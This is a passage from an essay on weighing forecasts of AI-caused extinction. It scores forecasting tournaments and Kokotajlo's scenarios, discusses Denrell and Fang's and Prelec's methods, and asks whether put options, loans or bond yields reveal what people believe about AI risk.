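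### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

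| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratios in favour of trusting the experts on AI progress. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65, which would take the onlooker from even odds to 98%. But all four came from the same surge in what language models could do, so it is safer to treat them as more like one result with a ratio of 3 or 4, which would take the onlooker to between 75% and 80%.

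Neither group predicted the olympiad result well, since even the experts thought it very unlikely. A forecaster who had given it 50% in 2022 would deserve more credit than either group, provided she had recorded that forecast at the time.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their greater accuracy about AI seems to reflect general optimism about technology more than forecasting skill.

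Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so skilled forecasters had little chance to stand out. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the extended trend.

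Given these results, Bob can't dismiss the experts' 3% by saying that superforecasters are better at forecasting. Anne also can't dismiss the superforecasters' 0.38% by saying that they don't know the field, because outside AI, not knowing the field didn't make their forecasts less accurate.

The institute also found that individuals' short-range accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each of the various risks by 2100. So neither Anne, whose estimate of AI risk is high, nor Bob, whose estimate is low, can count the most accurate forecasters' views as independent support. The finding doesn't show that skill at short-range questions is useless for long-range ones, because scores on 38 questions, only a few of them about AI, are a noisy measure of skill, and that noise can hide a correlation.

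People who underestimated AI's progress may also underestimate its danger, and the tournament allows a rough check on how much this matters. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of AI extinction by 2100 when they supposed that AGI, or AI with a comparably large effect on the world, would arrive by 2070. That raises the forecast from 0.38% to more than 1.5%. So if they were wrong only about how soon such AI will come, correcting the mistake would close a good part of the gap with the experts but hardly any of the gap with Anne. Most of her disagreement with them is about what the AI would do once it existed, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

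The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he does, but the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 if he doesn't. The superforecasters also put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 at one in a million. Someone who put it at 1% was nearly as confident that it wouldn't happen, so humanity's survival to 2030 would barely count against her forecast.

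### Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Group averages may hide a few individuals who see further. People most often suggest Daniel Kokotajlo as an example. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about how AI would develop in each of the next five years, and he later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*.

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) extracted 35 predictions from the sections on 2022 to 2024 and graded them.

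| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The successes include some that few people expected before ChatGPT, such as the prediction that AI companies would earn enough by 2023 to recover the cost of training their models within about a year, and a good estimate of how much computation the largest training run would use by 2024. The failures include a prediction that the shortage of AI chips would ease in 2024 because the industry would have built many new factories. The grader took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and at least one of the grades is debatable. The grader thought Kokotajlo was far off in saying that the hype would begin to fade in 2024, while a reader thought he was exactly right.

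Scott Alexander was more enthusiastic, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", though he then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would match people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected never came. Alexander is a friendly judge, since he was introducing a new scenario he had written with Kokotajlo.

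Kokotajlo reviewed his own record in an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had foreseen that developers would move from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then to groups of agents that check each other's work. He said he had made these predictions by thinking about what people could obviously do next with existing technology. He had also extended published trends in model size. He thought he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

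Kokotajlo extended the trend, which is also the method that beat the individual forecasters in the tournament. Some of his success may therefore come from taking a simple rule seriously when others thought its results sounded absurd. Either Anne or Bob could do the same without any special insight.

We can't easily turn 19 out of 35 into a likelihood ratio, because nobody has graded similar essays by other people from 2021. Vague predictions are also easier to get right than precise ones. And Kokotajlo's essay attracted graders because it already looked good. If fifty people had written such stories, we would expect the best one to look impressive even if all fifty people were equally skilled. Still, a detailed story can be wrong in many places, and this one held up better than its author expected.

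Kokotajlo's failed predictions are better evidence about privileged foresight than his successful ones. The grader thought he was better on technical claims than on wider social effects. His biggest miss was about what people would believe. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet until Western liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He told Collier that he was probably just wrong about this, though he thought the effects were hard to measure. Anne's claim 4 is also a prediction about what people will believe. A record like Kokotajlo's would support her on how quickly AI will improve but give her little authority on how the public will react.

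Collier, who finds parts of *AI 2027* implausible, asked how much his earlier success should increase her general trust in him. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the earlier scenario but has to predict more technological transitions correctly. Progress so far has been slower than it predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by his own group, the AI Futures Project, puts real progress at between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but the group considers that a worse measure. A forecaster who is too slow in one scenario and too fast in the next can still be well worth reading, but people who would act on her dates need to know about those errors.

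### Why a spectacular success can be a bad sign

Anne might have something more striking than a long list of grades, such as a correct prediction of a crash or a pandemic that nobody else saw coming. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment.

Suppose a market crashes in 5 years out of 100. A warning sign appears before 4 of the 5 crashes, but also in 19 of the 95 ordinary years. After the warning, the chance of a crash is 4 in 23, or about 17%. A careful forecaster who has to say "crash" or "no crash" will therefore always say "no crash", and will be wrong in 5 years. A forecaster who overreacts will say "crash" after every warning, and will be wrong in 20 years, counting the 19 false alarms and the one crash that came without a warning. But she will have predicted four crashes while the careful forecaster predicted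 none, so anyone who looks only at the crashes will think she is the better forecaster.

The mechanism works only when extreme outcomes are rare and the evidence for them is weak. Someone who weighs the evidence properly will then hardly ever make an extreme prediction. Those who do will mostly be people who overreact, so they will also make most of the correct extreme predictions.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economic forecasters. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with *Harvard Business Review*, Denrell (2013) says that the analyst who correctly called the largest number of unusual events (six) had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Sung Won Sohn came closest in the last period by predicting high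 inflation when the consensus was low. He credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The blog Daily Speculations criticized Denrell and Fang for using an unusual measure and only three years of survey data. But the argument doesn't depend much on the data. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed the same effect in a simulation. They compared a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who takes that forecast and always adds a large fixed amount. Over all cases, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64). Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's was smaller (1.16 against 1.35).

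Lerch and colleagues show that the illusion comes from sorting cases by what happened. It goes away if one sorts them by what the forecaster said. So Bob should ask for every warning Anne has given and count how many came true, rather than ask whether she warned of the last pandemic. If she gave probabilities, he can check whether about 20% of the things she put at 20% happened.

The 35 grades for Kokotajlo's scenario come closer to this standard, because the grader tried to include every meaningful prediction, right or wrong. Denrell and Fang's argument also has less force where dramatic change is common. Inflation usually stays near the consensus forecast, so a person who keeps predicting otherwise will usually be wrong. AI has repeatedly exceeded most forecasters' expectations, so someone who always predicted faster progress than others did would have had a good record for years, even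 if they couldn't tell when that prediction would stop being right.

H is as extreme as an outcome can be, and it can happen at most once. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, so Anne would have to rely on her record of predicting less extreme outcomes, where a few famous successes may count against her.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a test that, unlike those above, does not need questions with known answers. It is especially relevant to Anne because it can favour a minority whose members know they are in the minority.

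Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many because they know only that it is a large, historic city in that state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, so they say no and expect most people to get it wrong. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. If people also predict how others will vote, the average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote. The correct answer, "no," gets more votes than people predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

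Prelec and colleagues explain this with a biased coin. They compare two possible worlds. In the real one, Philadelphia isn't the capital and 60% of people say yes. In the other, it is the capital and 90% would say yes. People in the example know both percentages but not which world they are in. They start at even odds and treat their own opinion as evidence.

| | Share of people | Chance they give to Philadelphia being the capital | "Yes" votes they predict |
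| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say yes | 60% | 60% | 78% |
| Say no | 40% | 20% | 66% |
| Everyone, on average | | 44% | 73% |

On average, people predict that "yes" will get 73% of the vote, and it gets 60%. Every prediction must fall between 60% and 90%, because everyone is unsure which world they are in, so the vote for the wrong answer is always below the average prediction.

Confidence alone can't identify an informed minority. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions. On both, two thirds of people say yes and are 67% sure, while one third say no and are 83% sure. The correct answer is no to the first and yes to the second, so a method that uses only votes and confidence can't tell the cases apart. Anne therefore can't show that she belongs to an informed minority by being surer than Bob, but her predictions about other people might help show it.

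The method's 490 test questions came from several studies. Some covered state capitals or trivia, while others asked dermatologists whether skin lesions were malignant or asked art professionals and students to guess the prices of paintings. Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, compared with 14% fewer on trivia. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

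The paintings are the closest of these to a forecast of disaster. Most paintings are cheap, and everyone knows it, so people hesitate to call any particular one expensive. When a painting was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. A vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method corrects for this by accepting "expensive" with only about 25% of the votes. Much of the doubt about H may also rest on a shared, reasonable belief that disasters on this scale hardly ever happen. If so, a large majority against H is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

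According to PsyPost, Prelec said roughly that people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention. That seems to favor Anne, but the method works only under certain conditions, and a forecast like H fits nearly all of them poorly.

The method requires people to know roughly how the vote would go in each possible world. With state capitals, anyone can imagine how many people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. Nobody knows how many well-informed people would accept H in 2026 if it were true, or how many if it were false. If the danger stays hidden until the deadline, the two numbers could be the same, and then the vote would not help show whether H is true. The method can also pick a falsehood when people misjudge how common an opinion is for some other reason. For example, if 3% of people believe a baseless conspiracy theory and the public guesses that 1% do,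 the theory is surprisingly popular.

The model also assumes that people form their opinions independently, given the truth, and report them honestly. People who worry about AI talk to one another and read the same books, and so do their critics. Anyone who has seen a survey of AI researchers can copy the result into their prediction, which is then evidence only that they follow the news. Someone who wants H to win could deliberately predict very low support for it. Prelec and colleagues recommend paying people in a way that rewards honest answers on controversial subjects.

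The method can also find only what somebody in the crowd has evidence for. A few people in any large group know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody has seen how H turns out. Prelec and colleagues accept this limit, and suggest asking whether something is more likely than not given current evidence. With that wording, the method could still help Anne and Bob, because it might show whether people who know the evidence well lean further towards H than others realise, though not whether those people are right.

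The tournament is a rough first attempt at this test, and the result isn't encouraging for Anne's side. In the model, everybody underestimates support for the correct answer, even the people who give it. In the table, people who correctly say no expect 34% to agree with them and 40% do, while people who wrongly say yes expect 78% to agree and only 60% do. Overestimating how many people share your view is therefore a sign of being wrong, and the people most concerned about AI risk made this mistake about other people's forecasts.

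This is weak evidence, because the participants gave probabilities instead of votes, real people often assume that others think as they do, and H doesn't meet the conditions. Anne may also differ from those proponents, since she correctly expects Bob to disagree. The people who knew about Harrisburg also correctly predicted disagreement, but so can a member of a small sect who expects most people to reject its teachings.

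## Whether markets can test the belief

Tyler Cowen proposes judging Anne by what she does with her money, which is a simpler test than checking her past forecasts. Share prices depend on what investors believe, so if Anne expects no fall in prices before a catastrophe, she seems to be predicting that investors will stay unpersuaded until it happens. If she does expect a fall, she can profit from it.

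Suppose a share will be worth $100 if AI changes little and nothing if AI kills everyone. Investors who see a 1% chance of catastrophe will pay about $99. If they raise that estimate to 20%, they will pay only about $80 and would rather spend the other $20 while they can. So the price starts to fall long before most investors think H is probable.

But a belief in powerful AI can also push prices up. Suppose the investors who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% also think that AI will otherwise double the company's value. The share is then worth 80% × $200, or $160. These investors have accepted much of what Anne says, yet the price has risen by more than half. So a rising market doesn't prove that investors have ignored her.

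### The case for buying puts

A put option lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date, so it pays out if the market price falls below that price. In August 2026, Cowen advised worried people on Marginal Revolution to buy puts that pay only after a large fall, which makes them cheap, and to keep the rest of their money in shares. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on the puts. If the trouble they feared never came, they could think of the puts as a mistaken insurance policy.

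His main premise was that in most bad scenarios, visible trouble would let the owner of such puts cash in well before everyone died. He thought few if any of the worriers owned them, perhaps because deep down they didn't expect AI to turn out so badly.

Cowen was answering Tom Chivers, who had said that betting against the market would be a terrible idea if AI caused a boom, as he expected, and pointless if it killed everyone. Someone who buys a put option can lose only what she paid for it, and in a boom she still gains through her other investments. If AI is going to kill everyone, the put helps her only if prices collapse early enough for her to collect.

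Others argued that markets are bad at pricing such long-term risks. Cowen replied that this was all the more reason to buy. According to Marginal Revolution, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it was hard to know which shares to bet against, and Cowen answered that, if so, the risk can't be very systemic. A worried person could also avoid the problem by buying a put on a whole stock index.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, makes a different objection. He reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy. They suggested shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommend call options on stock indexes, which pay out if the market rises sharply. They believe that AI will transform the world and might then kill everyone, but the first belief matters more to an investor. Yglesias thinks the opposite of their view, in financial terms, is that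 AI is a bubble. He finds it a little embarrassing for them that their view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism about AI.

Cowen had already called long positions, meaning bets that prices will rise, "easy bets", because someone can be totally wrong and still earn a normal return for the risk. This is fair for a broad stock fund, but not for a call option, which can expire worthless. Concentrated bets on AI can also go badly. Cowen reports that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026. So people who make such bets do risk money, but on their beliefs about AI's power, not on H.

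### Working out when to buy

Suppose a put costs $1 and pays $20 if the market collapses. It breaks even if the owner has a 5% chance of collecting the payoff with time left to spend it. Suppose also that visible trouble precedes one in five catastrophes, and that nothing else makes the market fall.

A forecaster who gives H a 50% chance sees a 10% chance of a usable payoff (50% × 20%). She expects to get back $2 for every dollar she spends, so she should buy. A forecaster who gives H a 10% chance should not buy, because she sees only a 2% chance of a usable payoff and expects to get back 40 cents per dollar. The break-even credence is 25%, though this depends heavily on how often visible trouble comes first.

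| Share of catastrophes with visible trouble first | Lowest credence in H at which the put breaks even |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 6% |

If Cowen is right that most bad scenarios include visible trouble, even a forecaster who gives H a 10% probability should buy. A forecaster who expects almost no warning shouldn't buy, however sure she is of H. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of H but differ on whether to buy, only because they disagree about the warning.

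Cowen adds that if the world ends suddenly, a person who bought puts with her savings will not have consumed any less. This makes puts more attractive, because their cost matters only if she survives. If one catastrophe in five is preceded by visible trouble, the dividing line falls from 25% to about 21%. But this assumes that she would otherwise have left the money in the bank. A person who is nearly certain of doom might prefer to spend it or give it away now.

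Uncertainty about timing makes the put less attractive. Suppose the forecaster at 50% thinks the catastrophe is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years, and her put lasts for one. Her chance of a usable payoff this year is 1%, so she needs a put that pays 100 times its price. Cowen says that someone who expects calamities within ten years and sees the evidence piling up should buy some puts, even if she is unsure of the timing. He says she doesn't need ten-year contracts. That is good advice only if one-year puts are cheap enough.

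The calculation leaves out falls from other causes, which could also change the answer. If ordinary crashes alone justify the price of the put, any extra chance of a crash caused by AI makes it a bargain, even for a forecaster whose estimate is 10%. But sellers of such puts usually charge more than they expect to pay out.

### What declining to buy reveals

Suppose Anne, at 80%, declines the $1 put. If she is acting on her beliefs, she must think visible trouble comes first in fewer than about 6% of catastrophes. A forecaster at 10% who declines the same put need only think it comes first in fewer than half. Cowen's test is therefore somewhat informative about people who are nearly sure of H, but much less so about people like Chivers who see a smaller risk.

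Even for Anne, the inference needs several assumptions:

- She knows about the put and would take any bet that she expects to be profitable. Many people who worry about AI have never traded an option.
- She expects visible trouble to lower the price of whatever the put covers. AI companies might instead go on earning large profits while the danger grows.
- She expects the trouble to come before the put expires, and expects the seller to be able to pay.
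- Money would be worth as much to her during the crisis as it is now. If she wants to use it to prevent the catastrophe, a payout after the deadline comes too late.
- She has no better use for the dollar, such as a call option or a donation to safety research.

If all of these hold, Anne's refusal shows that she expects investors to stay calm until it is too late to collect. That is close to privileged foresight, but a person with privileged foresight could own puts, because investors might panic when it is too late to prevent the catastrophe but before it happens. Anne would then be right that people will be persuaded too late, and she could still make money from the panic.

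A put on an AI company could also pay off because people heeded warnings about AI. In November 2026, AI investments sold off after the American midterm elections, as investors worried about tighter regulation and permits for data centres. Someone who expects governments to restrain AI in time therefore has a reason to buy such puts, since she expects both to make money and to live to spend it.

### Betting on extinction directly

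A direct bet is a poor test of Anne's belief. If she bets Bob $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2036, she can lose the money but never collect.

Bob could instead pay Anne $100 now, and she could repay a larger sum in 2036 if everyone is still alive. Anne's 80% forecast gives her only a 20% chance of having to repay, so, ignoring ordinary interest, she should accept any repayment up to $500. Bob's forecast is 10%, so he should want at least $111. Both expect to gain from any figure in between. But Anne gains only if she spends the money before the end, and Bob then has to trust that she will be able to repay up to $500 in 2036.

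This bet is a loan, and at $500 Anne would be paying about 17% interest a year. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give a more extreme example. Suppose you think humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct next year, and that your income will otherwise stay the same. If you can borrow $10 at no interest, you expect to repay only $5. You should want to borrow at any rate below 100%.

Unlike a put, a loan doesn't depend on whether anyone else notices the danger in time, so it tests whether Anne believes H even if she expects the end to come without warning. But few people can borrow a large sum and repay nothing for ten years, and Anne may not want to leave her family in debt if she is wrong.

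### The argument from interest rates

If enough people expected transformative AI soon, interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a blog post in January 2023 and developed it in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They define transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It would either make people much richer or, if its goals conflicted with theirs, kill them. People who expect either outcome soon have less reason to save now, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

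The usual formula for this is the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = time discounting + σ × growth rate

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Time discounting covers both impatience and the chance of dying, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending from year to year. If time discounting is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. A 5% annual chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to the rate.

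Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They had no direct evidence about extinction, but they cite studies of people who learned about their own risk of death. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

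Chow and colleagues then calculated what the real interest rate on a 30-year loan should be under various forecasts of AI. With no chance of transformative AI, their model gives 2.8%.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

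The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting against government bonds, which lose value when rates rise. Paul Christiano, who now warns of a takeover within three years, had said publicly that he was making such a bet or had made one. So at least one prominent person who worries about AI has passed a test much like Cowen's.

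The model also shows why interest rates can't test H itself. In the 45% case, Chow and colleagues assumed that transformative AI had a 15% chance of killing everyone, which gave a rate of 5.9%. Raising that chance from zero to 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. If real rates rose to 6%, we might infer that investors expected AI to transform the world, but not whether they expected to survive it. Share prices are no clearer. A catastrophe would lower them and a boom would tend to raise them, but a boom could also lower them by raising interest rates.

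Some readers objected that the traders who set bond prices had never considered the question. A price can reflect only what somebody with money has thought about, and in early 2023 few trading firms can have estimated when transformative AI would arrive. In early 2020, share prices began to fall only well after attentive people could see that Covid would become a pandemic. The usual reply is that whoever notices something important that traders neglect can make a fortune, but one investor can't move the market for American government debt alone, and she may wait years for others to agree. She also gains little if the bet pays off only when she is about to die or everyone is about to be rich. If the objection is right, low rates in 2023 showed that investors were unpersuaded, but not that they had weighed the case and rejected it.

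### Interest rates in 2025 and 2026

Real interest rates have since risen. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, puts the American 30-year real yield, the return bond investors get above inflation, at around 3% in August, near an 18-year high. It hasn't fallen much since, if the 10-year real yield is a guide. The 10-year yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022.

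If expectations about AI explained the whole rise of about 1.4 percentage points in the 30-year yield, the model would imply that investors give transformative AI a little over a 20% chance by 2043. But heavy borrowing could also explain the rise. The US budget deficit is about 6% of GDP, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies issued almost $220 billion of bonds in the first part of 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025. This borrowing competes for savings, which can raise rates even if no lender expects AI to be transformative. Halperin, interviewed in March for Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), said that the 30-year rate, then 2.75%, was nothing like what we would see if investors shared the expectations common in San Francisco.

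In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tried to isolate the effect of AI on bond yields by studying 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when companies released new models. On the simple theory, impressive models should raise yields. Instead, long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the result was statistically significant over 15 trading days either side of a release, but not over 30.

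The fall suggests that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it is hard to tell what they conclude. In the simplest model, they either expect slower growth in consumption or see less chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance. If they think extinction has become less likely, the same progress that alarms Anne reassures them. Andrews and Farboodi also describe explanations in which investors expect faster growth. For example, AI might enrich shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more.

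In a model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. If that is possible, low rates don't show that investors doubt AI will transform the economy.

The result also depends on which releases are counted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) confirms that yields fall when companies release models that they keep under their own control. But yields rise by about a tenth of a percentage point around a typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The combined effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

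Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the real interest rate that investors expect in the long run, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Across the three-day periods around AI news, each of their four estimates of this rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

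Commentators also disagree about recent falls in the market. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, says the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points one day in October, despite high inflation figures, because of doubts about whether the AI investment boom can last. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, finds that the sell-off after the midterms didn't lower the market's forecast of yields further in the future. He concludes that government debt, not AI, has driven long-term yields up.

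They disagree about how much the AI investment boom affects bond yields. Investors have clearly considered AI by now, so the objection that they never thought about it is now much weaker for growth. It still has some force for extinction, which hardly comes up in these discussions. Anne may be right that most investors don't believe H, but she can't establish that from bond yields, nor can Cowen use them to show that investors have examined H and rejected it.
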